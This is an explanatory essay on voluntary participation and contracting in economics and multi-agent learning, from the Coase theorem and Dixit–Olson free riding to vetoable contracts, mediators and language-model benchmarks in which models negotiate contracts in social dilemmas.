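Economists usually treat the first problem as an objection to the *Coase theorem*, the name later given to Coase's argument about contracts. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) give a modern version that adds complete information to Coase's conditions of clear rights and costless bargaining. They say nobody has proved the theorem in full generality. Economists also disagree about what the theorem is, and Medema (2020) points out that some accept versions that others consider demonstrably false.

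Coase's own numerical examples each involved two parties, one of which harmed the other, so neither could sit back and let someone else solve the problem. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that earlier treatments had missed part of what makes an agreement voluntary. An agent must be free to stay away from the negotiations altogether. Their game therefore has two stages:

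1. Each agent decides independently whether to take part.
2. Those who take part bargain with each other, without friction, as Coase described.

### Six agents and one project

Suppose six agents could carry out a project that costs 2.5 in total and brings each of them a benefit of 1, whether or not they help pay for it. The participants go ahead if their combined benefit exceeds the cost, and they split the cost equally.

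| Participants | Does the project go ahead? | Each participant gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.17 | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.38 | 1 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.50 | 1 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.58 | – |

Full participation is not an equilibrium, because any agent that leaves raises its payoff from 0.58 to 1. Participants also gain by leaving when there are four or five of them. With exactly three, no agent gains by changing its choice. A participant that left would stop the project and get 0 instead of 0.17, and an outsider that joined would get 0.38 instead of 1. This equilibrium is efficient, since the six agents together gain 3.5 whenever the project goes ahead, but each outsider gets six times as much as each participant.

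Nobody taking part is also an equilibrium, because a single agent that joined could not pay for the project alone. The group then gets nothing, although every agent would gain if all six shared the cost.

Palfrey and Rosenthal, in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed a similar game without bargaining, where each agent can make a fixed contribution and the project needs a certain number of contributors. They compared a rule that refunds contributions if the project fails with one that does not. The efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium under both rules. A refund reduces the risk of contributing, but an agent still does better by staying out if enough others contribute.

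### When nobody knows who will pay

The equilibrium with three participants requires the agents to know which three will take part. There are 20 possible trios, and every agent would rather be left out. If the agents are identical and have no way to assign roles, a natural approach is to look for an equilibrium in which each takes part with the same probability p. According to Nöldeke and Peña (2020), Dixit and Olson justify this approach informally.

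Let P(k) be the probability that exactly k of the other five agents take part. Joining gains an agent 1/6 if exactly two others take part, because it makes the project possible. If three or more others take part, the project happens anyway and joining only costs the agent its share. The agent is indifferent when:

P(2) · 1/6 = P(3) · 2.5/4 + P(4) · 2.5/5 + P(5) · 2.5/6

This gives p ≈ 19.5%, so at least three agents take part only 9.3% of the time. Each agent's expected payoff is 0.054, less than a tenth of the 0.58 it would get if all six shared the cost.

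Suppose taking part also lowers each agent's payoff by a small amount k, even if the project fails, for example because negotiating takes time. The equilibrium with three participants disappears once k exceeds 1/6. At k = 0.2, three participants would give up a total of 0.6 to secure a group gain of 3.5, but each would end up with a loss. If the project cost 2.9 instead of 2.5, any k above 0.033 would eliminate this equilibrium.

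The equilibrium in which every agent has the same chance p of taking part is far more fragile. Once k exceeds about 0.0076, less than 1% of an agent's benefit from the project, no positive value of p makes agents indifferent between joining and staying out, so the only equilibrium in which all agents behave alike is the one where nobody takes part.

Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient in their own model, but even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient equilibrium. They outlined a form of coercion that would restore efficiency. In the six-agent example, requiring everyone to take part would raise each agent's expected payoff from 0.054 to 0.58 if they would otherwise choose at random. Agents that expected to choose at random would therefore all have reason to welcome the rule, but an agent that expected to be one of the three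 outsiders would oppose it.

*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects fell short of full efficiency, but voluntary participation did somewhat less damage than Dixit and Olson had predicted. Learning agents may also do better than predicted, since they can settle into different roles during training, as LIO agents did in the Escape Room.

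### Staying out now and buying in later

Ellingsen and Paltseva discuss two objections to Dixit and Olson. One is that the theorem requires well-defined property rights, which people lack over a project if they cannot exclude those who do not pay. The other is that the game has efficient equilibria, and it is unclear why rational players could not coordinate on one.

To meet both objections, they give an example in which the owner can exclude others and every equilibrium where the players choose with certainty is inefficient. Two families share an island without electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a low-quality cable costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The best joint choice is the high-quality cable, which brings a total gain of 48 − 32 = 16, or 8 each.

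Suppose family A refuses to contribute, knowing that it can negotiate for access once the cable is in place. If the families split the gain from access equally, family B faces this choice:

high-quality cable: 24 − 32 + 24/2 = 4

low-quality cable: 20 − 25 + 20/2 = 5

Family B buys the low-quality cable and gets 5. Family A pays 10 for access worth 20, so its refusal has earned it 10 instead of 8. The two families' decisions about whether to take part in the purchase have these payoffs, with A's first:

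| | B takes part | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A takes part | 8, 8 | 5, 10 |
| A stays out | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |

If one family takes part, the other does better by staying out. There is also an equilibrium in which each takes part with probability 5/7, so they make the efficient purchase 51% of the time and buy no cable 8% of the time.

In the contract-signing model described earlier, all consistent equilibria with two players are efficient. This example also has only two players, but it differs because family A can stay out of the investment and still make a deal afterwards. Ellingsen and Paltseva identify two features of voluntariness as Dixit and Olson define it. An agent can commit to ignoring all offers for as long as it likes, which they consider uncontroversial. It also cannot make an offer while it does so, which they consider more debatable.

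They also study larger groups, where the outcome depends on how well outsiders can bargain for access. Suppose there are six agents, fixed costs are negligible, and the value of the good to each agent is twice the square root of the total spent on it. If outsiders keep half the value of access, all six agents join from the start, spend 36, and share a total gain of 36. If outsiders keep three quarters, only three agents join. They spend about 14, and the total gain falls to about 31. Each outsider gains 5.6 and each member gains 4.7.

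### Free riding that no consistent equilibrium avoids

In the six-agent project, three participants are enough for an efficient outcome. Other games need every agent's contribution, so an agent that stays out causes waste even if the others cooperate. In their later contract-signing model, Ellingsen and Paltseva showed that all consistent equilibria are inefficient in some games with more than two players and voluntary participation.

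Okada gives an example with four players. Each player has 10 units, which it can keep or contribute to a public good. Each unit contributed brings 0.4 to every player, including the contributor. A player who contributes alone loses 0.6 per unit, so without a contract nobody contributes and each player keeps 10.

| Players who negotiate | What they contribute | Each participant gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
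|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Everything | 16 | – | 64 |
| 3 | Everything | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | Nothing | 10 | 10 | 40 |

A player gains 6 by leaving a group of four. A second player would not leave too, because the remaining two would then stop contributing and its payoff would fall from 12 to 10. So three players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, and their total payoff is 6 lower than if all four contributed.

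The other three players could try to prevent this by announcing that they will contribute only if all four do. But once the fourth has stayed out, the three are better off contributing, because each then gets 12 instead of 10. The fourth player knows this and ignores the announcement. A contract that takes effect only if all four accept it could make the announcement binding.

### Okada's case for renegotiation

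Okada objects that a group of three should not be the final outcome, because all four players can gain from another agreement. They have 58 between them and could have 64. If they split the extra 6 equally, the outsider gets 23.5 and the others get 13.5 each.

In Okada's model, the three participants can foresee this division, which seems to make staying out even more attractive, and avoid signing the contract that gives the outsider such a strong position. His model adds a participation decision to the bargaining with random proposers described earlier. At the start of each round, players who have not joined decide whether to join, and then only those who have joined bargain. Until all players have joined and agreed, there is a small probability ε at the end of each round that negotiations stop and the players act under the current contract.

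Applying this to the four-player example shows why staying out no longer pays. Suppose one player stays out of the first round and everyone expects it to join in the next. If the other three sign a contract to contribute everything, each of them can expect 13.5 after the outsider joins. If they sign nothing, all four players will bargain from 10 each, and each can expect 16. The risk is that negotiations stop before the outsider joins, which would leave the three with 10 each instead of 12. Waiting is better for them if:

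(1 − ε) · 16 + ε · 10 > (1 − ε) · 13.5 + ε · 12

This holds as long as ε is below about 56%. The player that stayed out then expects 16 − 6ε, which is less than the 16 it could have had by joining immediately, so it joins. Waiting is in the others' own interest, so they never have to carry out a threat they would rather avoid.

Okada proves that if ε is small enough, there is an efficient equilibrium in which everyone joins in the first round. He needs several conditions:

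- Players have complete information and can write binding contracts at no cost.
- Players who have joined cannot leave, and a contract stays in force until all participants agree to replace it.
- Doing nothing is an equilibrium of the original game, and an efficient outcome requires every player to do something.
- Players' choices in each round depend only on who has joined and which contract is in force, apart from their responses to the current proposal.

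The model also has an equilibrium in which nobody ever joins. Okada excludes it by requiring each player to have a single best choice in the participation decisions they face in equilibrium. The equilibrium fails this requirement because, when nobody else joins, a player does equally well by joining or staying out. As with consistent equilibrium, learning agents may not meet this requirement.

He also has a stronger result for games where groups create enough extra value by combining. In every equilibrium of this kind, all players eventually join and reach an efficient outcome with probability one.

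An experiment that Okada cites, by Kosfeld and colleagues (2009), gives his argument some support. Groups of four people could set up an institution to provide a public good. They were reluctant to set one up if someone stayed out, and about 75% of the institutions they formed included everyone.

Renegotiation does not help in every model, though. Okada notes that Anderlini and Felli (2001) found that renegotiation could prevent any agreement when players had to pay to take part in each round and sometimes forgot earlier events. Ray, summarizing his work with Hyndman, reports in *Principal-Agent Relationships* that some four-player games have only inefficient equilibria of the kind Okada studies, even when players can write permanently binding agreements and change them by consent.

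The timing of actions also matters. Okada's players act only after negotiations end, so a new contract can still correct an inefficient plan. On the island, family B has already laid the low-quality cable when the families negotiate access, and no later agreement can recover what they lost. Learning agents that bargain while acting may be closer to the island case.

### When refusing leaves an agent alone

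The opposite danger is that an agent accepts a bad offer because refusing has become even worse. *Contracting with externalities and outside options* (2006) shows that all equilibria of the type it studies are efficient if agents do not fail to coordinate and an agent's payoff from leaving the negotiations does not depend on what the others do. When that payoff does depend on the others, all of these equilibria may be inefficient.

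Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, analyses this for a *principal*, meaning one party that offers contracts to several others. The principal announces all its offers publicly, and the agents accept or refuse them at the same time. An equilibrium in which everyone accepts must meet this participation constraint for each agent:

payoff from accepting ≥ payoff from refusing when all the others accept

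In the principal's best equilibrium, each agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so the principal's profit is the total gain minus what the agents could get by refusing. The principal therefore has a reason to reduce the payoff from refusing, even if this also reduces the total gain somewhat.

If one agent's contract has no effect on agents who refuse, the principal cannot change what they get by refusing, and it chooses an efficient outcome. It tends to sign too few contracts when they benefit those who refuse, as with a public good, and too many when they harm those who refuse. These last two results require that the total gain depends only on the total amount the principal trades, and that all agents trade in the same increments.

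Segal observes that a provider of a public good can therefore reach the efficient level by excluding everyone who does not contribute. The provider must commit to this in advance. The families on the island could not commit, because once the cable was in place, both gained from a deal on access.

### Three agents approached one at a time

A small example shows how contracts that harm those who refuse can leave a whole group worse off. Each of three agents can sign a contract with a principal or stay free. A free agent earns 12 if all three are free, 8 if two are free and 2 if it is the only one. An agent under contract earns only its payment and is worth 9 to the principal. Without contracts, the agents earn 36 in total. If all three sign, the agents and the principal together gain only 27, so the contracts are wasteful.

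Suppose the principal approaches each agent once, in a fixed order, and everyone sees what the earlier agents chose. The outcome follows from working backwards:

1. If the first two agents have signed, the third would get 2 by refusing, so it accepts 2. If only one of them has signed, it would get 8 by refusing, and the principal is willing to pay 8 for work worth 9.
2. If the first agent has signed, the second knows that refusing will not stop the principal. The third will sign for 8, which leaves the second alone with 2. So the second accepts 2.
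3. If the first agent refuses, the principal would have to pay 12 to the second and 8 to the third, or 20 for work worth 18. It gives up, and all three agents keep 12. So the first agent signs only for 12.

The principal pays 12 + 2 + 2 = 16 and makes a profit of 11. The second and third agents are each 10 worse off than they would be without contracts, although both could have refused. The first agent loses nothing, but once it accepts, the others no longer gain by refusing.

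The table compares this with offers that the principal makes to all three agents at once.

| Offers | Payments | Agents' total | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36 | 0 |
| One at a time | 12, 2, 2 | 16 | 11 |
| All at once, equal | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 21 |
| All at once, unequal | 12, 8, 2 | 22 | 5 |

Equal offers of 2 earn the principal the most, but they work only if each agent expects the others to accept. If all three expect refusal, they all refuse and each keeps 12. Unequal offers remove this risk. The first agent can accept 12 whatever the others do, the second can accept 8 knowing the first will accept, and the third can accept 2 knowing both will. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* studies schemes of this type, in which a principal ranks the agents and makes acceptance the best choice for each in turn.

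Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, rule out coordination failure among agents and show that the problem still arises. They also assume that an agent's payoff from refusing rises with the number of free agents. If the principal can approach each agent only once, the equilibrium is unique and has two phases. The principal first makes good offers to several agents at the same time, then approaches the rest one by one with much lower offers, close to the worst payoff an agent could get by refusing.

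If the principal can return to agents that refused, there are several equilibria, and in some the agents can hold out for a while. More patient agents can delay longer, but they always give in after a finite time. Their average payoff over time stays clearly below what they would get if all of them remained free.

These results complicate the definition of exploitation. In the three-agent example, the second agent gets 2 whether it accepts or refuses, so the contract satisfies its participation constraint. Chelărescu's measure, which uses no incentives as its baseline, would still give an exploitation score of 12 − 2 = 10. With two agents, either one can usually prevent an agreement by refusing, but here no agent can do so after the first has signed. Requiring all three signatures would protect them, because a single refusal would leave no one bound and each agent would demand 12.

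### Offers that agents cannot see

The principal's strategy depends on agents knowing what the others have accepted. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that when offers are public, a principal can under some conditions use divide-and-conquer offers in equilibrium, but not when each agent sees only its own offer. Their result assumes that an agent who gets an unexpected offer still believes the others got the offers it expected them to get.

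Secrecy creates a different risk because later contracts can reduce the value of one that an agent has already accepted. Segal gives an example in which two firms buy goods from the same supplier and resell them at a price of 1 minus the total quantity. The combined profit of all three is highest if the firms sell 0.5 units in total. Suppose the first firm buys 0.25 units for 0.125, which is what those units would sell for at a price of 0.5. The supplier and the second firm can then increase their joint profit by trading 0.375 units instead of 0.25. The price falls to 0.375, and the first firm loses about 0.031. A fully rational firm would foresee this and refuse those terms, but one that learns by trial and error might have to take the loss first.

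### Efficient and still exploitative

An efficient outcome does not prove that the right to refuse has protected anyone. Segal also considers a principal that can make its dealings with each agent depend on how the others respond. The principal's best plan is to offer an efficient outcome and threaten to impose the harshest available punishment on any agent that refuses.

In the three-agent example, the principal could offer to leave all the agents free if each pays it 10. The agents that accept also agree that if one refuses, the principal will put the other two under contract. A lone refuser would get 2, and an agent that pays keeps 12 − 10 = 2, so each is willing to pay. The total is the full 36, but the principal takes 30 of it without contributing anything.

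Such a plan makes each agent's answer decisive, which is unrealistic in a large group where agents sometimes fail to respond. If each acceptance is lost 1% of the time, a plan that treats silence as refusal would punish someone by mistake in 3% of cases with three agents and 63% with a hundred. Segal proves that if groups grow fast enough relative to the rate of such errors, a single agent's answer eventually has almost no effect on the outcome, and contracting becomes inefficient again.

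## Contracts that any learning agent can veto

In the three-agent example, the free agents could have kept their total of 36 if contracts had needed all three signatures. Christoffersen and colleagues gave learning agents a rule of this kind, in which one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or refuse it. If they all accept, the environment enforces its transfers in the game that follows. If any agent refuses, they all play the original game without transfers.

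An agent that refuses therefore cannot benefit from the others going ahead, the way outsiders do in Dixit and Olson's game. The others' acceptance also cannot make refusing worse.

### A transfer of 1.5

If both agents accept the earlier contract for the prisoner's dilemma, in which a defector owes the other agent 1.5, their payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
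| A defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Any transfer above 1 would make cooperating the better choice. Both agents have reason to accept, since a refusal would lead to mutual defection.

A veto also gives agents a reason to refuse bad contracts. Suppose A proposes the same contract but adds a fee that B must pay A in every case. The fee does not affect the choice between cooperating and defecting, so both agents still cooperate if B accepts.

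| Fee from B to A | B's best answer | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accept | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | Accept | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | Either | 0 if B accepts | −2 |
| 1.2 | Refuse | −2 | −2 |

If B refuses a fee of 1.2, it gets −2 instead of −2.2, and this benefit comes in the same game. An agent can therefore learn by trial and error to refuse bad contracts and accept good ones, once both agents know how to play with and without a contract. Chelărescu's reject-reward action gave the recipient no such immediate benefit.

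### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that all subgame-perfect equilibria of the game with contracts are efficient. This is stronger than Yamada's theorem, which shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists. The proof uses the payoff each agent expects from refusing. Let rᵢ be agent i's expected payoff in the original game, and let W* be the highest total payoff the group can achieve.

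1. Agent i accepts a contract that gives it more than rᵢ and refuses one that gives it less.
2. A contract can make an efficient plan stable by requiring any agent that departs from the plan to pay more than it could gain. Transfers only move reward between agents, so the total is still W*.
3. Suppose the agents instead ended up with a lower total, W. The proposer could offer an efficient contract that gave every other agent slightly more than it was getting, and they would all accept.
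4. The proposer would keep almost all of the difference, W* − W. It would therefore gain by changing its proposal, so the inefficient outcome was not an equilibrium.

The same reasoning shows how much the proposer can take:

proposer's payoff = W* − Σᵢ rᵢ

where the sum runs over the other agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is −2 − (−2) = 0, which is what A gets with a fee of 1.

The theorem requires that agents can observe the full state of the game and have a sufficiently rich set of possible contracts. Both conditions matter for the second step, because a contract cannot penalize an agent for a defection that cannot be detected, and it cannot support an efficient plan if the available transfers are too small or depend on the wrong actions.

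If several responders answer at the same time, mutual refusal can also be an equilibrium, as in Ellingsen and Paltseva's signing game. This equilibrium disappears when two responders answer in turn, because the second knows that its answer will decide the outcome once the first has accepted.

In the journal version of the paper, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) show that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare even when agents cannot observe everything. They describe the choice of this set as a trade-off, because agents have to explore the contracts before they can benefit from them.

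### Who keeps the gain

An efficient outcome can still be unfair. With a fee of 1, A gets the whole gain from cooperation. The veto protects what an agent could get without the contract, but doesn't entitle the agent to a share of the gain.

How much this protects an agent depends on what agents expect after a refusal. As with Yamada's agreements, an agent can still be exploited if refusing would lead to a worse equilibrium than the one the agents would have reached without negotiating.

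Christoffersen and colleagues also show that the outcome can be inefficient when two agents can propose contracts. Their proof of efficiency requires a single proposer that keeps whatever a better contract adds to the total reward. When several agents can propose, each may prefer a different contract, and none can be sure of keeping the extra gain.

A different voting rule allows more equal divisions. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, consider a game in which players promise each other payments and then vote on whether to keep the promises. A single vote against them voids them all. One of their examples has these payoffs:

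| | B stays | B moves |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| A moves | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Without promises, both stay and get 0. If A makes a binding promise to pay B 1 when both move, moving together gives B −2. B would also get −2 by staying while A moves, so moving together is now an equilibrium and A has no reason to offer more. B ends up 2 worse off than without the promise.

The vote can prevent this. In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, A promises 6, both agents vote to keep the promise, and they move together for payoffs of 4 and 3. If A promises anything else, both vote to void it and then stay.

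B's threat to void a smaller promise is credible, even though B would benefit from any promise above 3, because A also votes to void it and B's vote alone cannot keep it in force. When only B has a vote, as in the proposer's game above, B accepts anything that leaves it with more than 0, so A can keep almost all of the joint gain of 7. Giving both agents a vote makes a more equal split possible but also brings back the risk of mutual refusal.

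Geffner and colleagues consider such a vote unrealistic in most settings, because it lets players cancel contracts meant to bind others. They propose instead that players make small promises in stages. In each round, players can add promises up to a fixed cap, and another round begins only if they all agree. A refusal ends the negotiations but leaves earlier promises in force.

With a cap of 1, A can promise B another 1 in each of six rounds and reach the same payoffs of 4 and 3. If either departs from the plan, they end the negotiations and both stay, for payoffs of 0. The cap keeps this fallback stable because an agent loses 2 by moving while the other stays, and a single round of promises cannot make up for that.

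The researchers prove that staged promises can achieve nearly everything the vote can, apart from some degenerate cases, but not that players will find the equilibria that achieve it. However, a player can stop the process after the first round, which limits how far the promises can push the group towards a bad outcome.

### Teaching agents what a contract is worth

A more basic difficulty is that a contract has no obvious value to learning agents until they know how to behave under it. Transfers change the group's total reward only if they change what the agents do. If both agents in the prisoner's dilemma choose at random, each gets −1.5 on average with or without the 1.5 transfer, so early experience gives them no reason to accept the contract.

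Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five domains with two, four and eight agents. They ran each experiment five times. The domains included one-move games such as the prisoner's dilemma and longer games that simulate traffic, pollution and the use of a shared resource. Ordinary training fell short because agents had to learn how to act, what to propose and what to accept at the same time.

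Their remedy is Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation learning, or MOCA, which separates these tasks:

1. Agents first play under many different contracts. They learn how to act under each one and how much reward it brings them.
2. They then learn which contracts to propose and accept, using what they learned in the first phase.

By the second phase, an agent can compare the −1 it would get under a contract with the −2 it would get in the original game, so it no longer has to judge the contract by how two untrained agents happened to behave under it.

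MOCA also softens the veto during training by counting the answers of only two sampled agents. This makes it much easier for a large group to discover useful contracts. Suppose one of eight agents proposes a contract and each of the other seven accepts at random half the time. All seven would accept less than 1% of the time, but two sampled agents would both accept 25% of the time.

If training randomly draws the two agents whose answers count from the seven responders, an agent that is alone in refusing has only a 29% chance of being drawn. A contract that benefits six responders and harms the seventh would take effect 71% of the time, so the proposer may learn to offer contracts that a full veto would block. With only two agents, a sample of two leaves the veto intact, so the results for pairs are better evidence about real refusal than the results for groups of four and eight.

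The experiments also used a narrower set of contracts than the theorem requires. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the algorithm fixes the condition for payment in advance and learns only the amount. An agent can propose a fine of 1.5 for defecting, for example, but someone else has already decided that the contract should discourage defection. This makes learning much easier and leaves open whether agents could invent useful contracts themselves.

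### Contracts that bind actions

A contract can also commit agents to actions instead of payments. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied a three-player game in which each player starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. The player with the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, which is shared if there is a tie.

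If everyone discards, each player gets 1/3. Two players that exchange chips can get 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing, but each is tempted to accept a chip and then discard its own. Ordinary learners soon discarded everything.

The researchers then let players offer contracts at every step. An offer names a partner, an action for the partner and an action the player promises in return. If two players make matching offers, the environment blocks every other action, so they cannot break the contract. When two of the three players had this ability, they learned to exchange chips and consistently shared the prize. When all three had it, they competed to form pairs, signed more contracts and discarded fewer chips.

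Here, a player can refuse to sign a contract but cannot stop the other two from signing one. If they do, the excluded player's payoff falls from 1/3 to 0. Under Christoffersen and colleagues' rule, it could have vetoed the alliance and kept its 1/3. The total prize is always 1, so no proposer could offer a contract that all three players would prefer to an equal split.

Hughes and colleagues also tried a less strict form of enforcement, in which a player that signed had six steps to take the promised action and received a penalty of 1 if it failed. This exposed a problem with voluntary contracts, because an agent can avoid the penalty either by keeping its promise or by never signing. Early in training, agents act almost at random and often break their contracts, so they learn that signing leads to penalties and stop signing before they are able to keep their promises.

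To prevent this, the researchers sometimes forced agents to sign. When two agents had no contract in force, the training procedure picked a contract at random and made each agent offer it with a probability of at least 50%. The agents first signed contracts to discard their chips, and later learned to sign contracts to exchange them. The researchers measured the results in separate games without forced signing.

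Forced signing and MOCA both restrict refusal during training so that agents can learn to refuse well later. Without this restriction, an agent may refuse contracts only because its early experience of them was poor. A trained agent's refusal is more informative because the agent has had a chance to learn what the contract is worth.

### Committing to a joint plan

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, combine binding actions with a full veto. Each step of their game has three stages:

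1. Every agent announces an action that it is willing to take.
2. The agents see all the proposals and decide whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If everyone commits, they carry out the plan. If anyone refuses, all of them choose their actions freely.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can propose to cooperate without risk because the proposal binds it only if the other agent commits too. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with these conditional commitments, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium and no other equilibrium is better for either agent.

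Their learning method resembles LIO in one respect, because each agent calculates how its own choices influence others. When an agent learns what to propose, it takes into account how the proposal changes the probability that the others commit. An additional training term favours plans that suit the other agents' interests. When it learns whether to commit, the benefit depends on:

(value of the plan − value of acting freely) · probability that all the others commit

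In the prisoner's dilemma, the first factor is −1 − (−2) = 1. If the other agent commits only 10% of the time, the benefit of committing is 0.1, so learning starts slowly and speeds up as the agents commit more often. If a plan is worse than acting freely, the first factor is negative and the agent learns to refuse it.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method in one-shot, repeated and longer social dilemmas. Agents using it learned faster and earned higher returns than independent learners, agents with reward-transfer contracts and agents with a mediator. In a decentralised version, agents estimate each other's policies instead of accessing them directly.

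A plan without reward transfers can succeed only if every agent prefers it to acting freely. In the Escape Room, the agent at the lever would get −1 from a plan that sends the other agent to the door and 0 by staying put, so it would refuse, even though the joint gain is 9. A reward-transfer contract could give that agent part of the gain. Zhu and colleagues avoid transfers because changing agents' rewards may not be feasible in practice.

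### Mediators that agents may decline

Agents can also let a *mediator* act for them. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator alongside the agents. At each opportunity, an agent either commits to the mediator or chooses its own action, and the mediator can act differently depending on which agents have committed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can act for agents that commit to it, cooperating if both commit and defecting if only one does. With the usual payoffs, committing gives an agent −1 if the other also commits and −2 if the other defects. Defecting gives −2 in both cases, so committing is never worse. Without a mediator, agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With one, they committed about 96% of the time, and when both committed, the mediator cooperated for them 98% of the time.

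In larger groups, some agents may decline and still benefit from the others' cooperation. Ivanov and colleagues studied this in a public goods game for three agents, each with one unit to contribute. The game doubles the total contribution and divides it equally among all three. If all contribute, each nets 1. If only two contribute, they each net 1/3 and the third nets 4/3.

A mediator that simply maximises the payoffs of those who have committed will contribute whenever at least two agents commit. The third agent then does better by declining, since 4/3 is more than 1. The researchers therefore added two constraints to the mediator's training:

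- An agent that commits should get at least as much as it would by declining.
- An agent that declines should get no more than it would by committing.

The first is a participation constraint, and the second reduces cooperation when someone declines. With three agents, the best mediator contributes only 75% of the time when two have committed and the third declines. This lowers the third agent's expected gain to 0.75 · 4/3 = 1, so it no longer benefits from declining. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time in this situation, close to the calculated optimum.

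The table shows the agents' rewards as a share of the maximum, along with how often they committed.

| Agents | Reward, no mediator | Reward, unconstrained mediator | Reward, constrained mediator | Committed, unconstrained | Committed, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 65% | 89% | 66% | 92% |
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% | 83% | 16% | 96% |
| 25 | 0% | 1% | 82% | 12% | 93% |

Agents in these experiments were free to decline, but they still cooperated at a high rate because the mediator responded to refusals in ways that made declining unprofitable.

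A full veto would give the agents a stronger reason to accept, since a refusal would end all cooperation. But it would make the group more vulnerable to mistaken refusals, which learning agents would make regularly if they continued to explore. Suppose each of three agents refuses at random 10% of the time. All three accept 73% of the time, so the group would get 73% of the maximum under a full veto. It would get 85% with the 75% rule, because two agents could still cooperate when the third refused. In a group of 25 with the same refusal rate, a full veto would leave only a 7% chance of cooperation.

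Ivanov and colleagues also varied how long a commitment lasts. If agents can join or leave at every step, the mediator must make committing worthwhile at every step. If they commit for ten steps at a time, committing only has to be worthwhile over the ten steps as a whole. Longer commitments gave the mediator more power to raise the group's reward, but they also prevent an agent from leaving as soon as it starts to lose out.

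### Language models that sign or refuse

Language models can read a contract and compare it with the alternative without learning through thousands of games. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoopEval* with six models in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which players gain by undercutting each other's prices. They told each model to maximise its own points.

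In the contract version, every player proposes a set of payments that depend on the players' actions. The players vote for all the proposals they approve of, and the one with the most votes wins. Each player then accepts or rejects the winning proposal before choosing an action. The researchers compared contracts with mediators that players could decline and with repeated play.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones.

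| Rule | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts recovered about 80% of the possible gain even though players could refuse them. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time, and players accepted the winning contract even more often. Selecting for higher individual payoffs increased cooperation under contracts but reduced it in the original game.

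Good contracts were easier to write for some games than for others. In the public goods game, 94% of proposals would have made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did. In the trust game, where the two players have different roles, most models wrote contracts that did this only 50–67% of the time.

The gains were unequal. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, partly because it was sometimes too generous to players that defected, and GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Still, all six models did better on average with contracts than without them. A working participation constraint should produce this result, although a model could still have accepted a bad contract in individual games.

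Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts make mutual cooperation possible in equilibrium. Contracts don't guarantee it, because mutual refusal followed by mutual defection remains an equilibrium, though the models usually avoided it. Most of the models were released in 2025. The researchers ran each combination of models and rules only three times, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

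A newer test, from *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), gives models more freedom to negotiate. Two players move across a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. To move onto a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points, and each leftover chip is worth 5. Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards.

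Before moving, the players have up to eight turns to negotiate a contract, and they play without one if they cannot agree. The researchers compared three types:

- In the first, players agree to pay for each other's moves on particular squares. A judge model turns the agreement into a structured contract, which both players must accept. The game then makes the transfers automatically.
- In the second, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and the judge rereads the negotiation at each turn to decide whether it covers a move.
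- In the third, players promise each other a share of their final points, and both must accept the structured terms.

Half of the boards are asymmetric. The red player can reach the goal alone, but the blue player needs at least one red chip. If it needs exactly one, the red player gets 70 points without a deal and the blue player gets 0. If the red player gives up a chip for nothing, it falls to 65 points and the blue player rises to 75. A one-for-one swap gives both 70, so the red player still gains nothing by agreeing. If the blue player instead promises 10 points in return for the chip, the red player ends with 75 and the blue player with 65, so both do better than they would without a deal.

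Without contracts, models performed poorly on asymmetric boards. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. Contracts also reduced the risk that a player would break a promise to pay for another's future moves.

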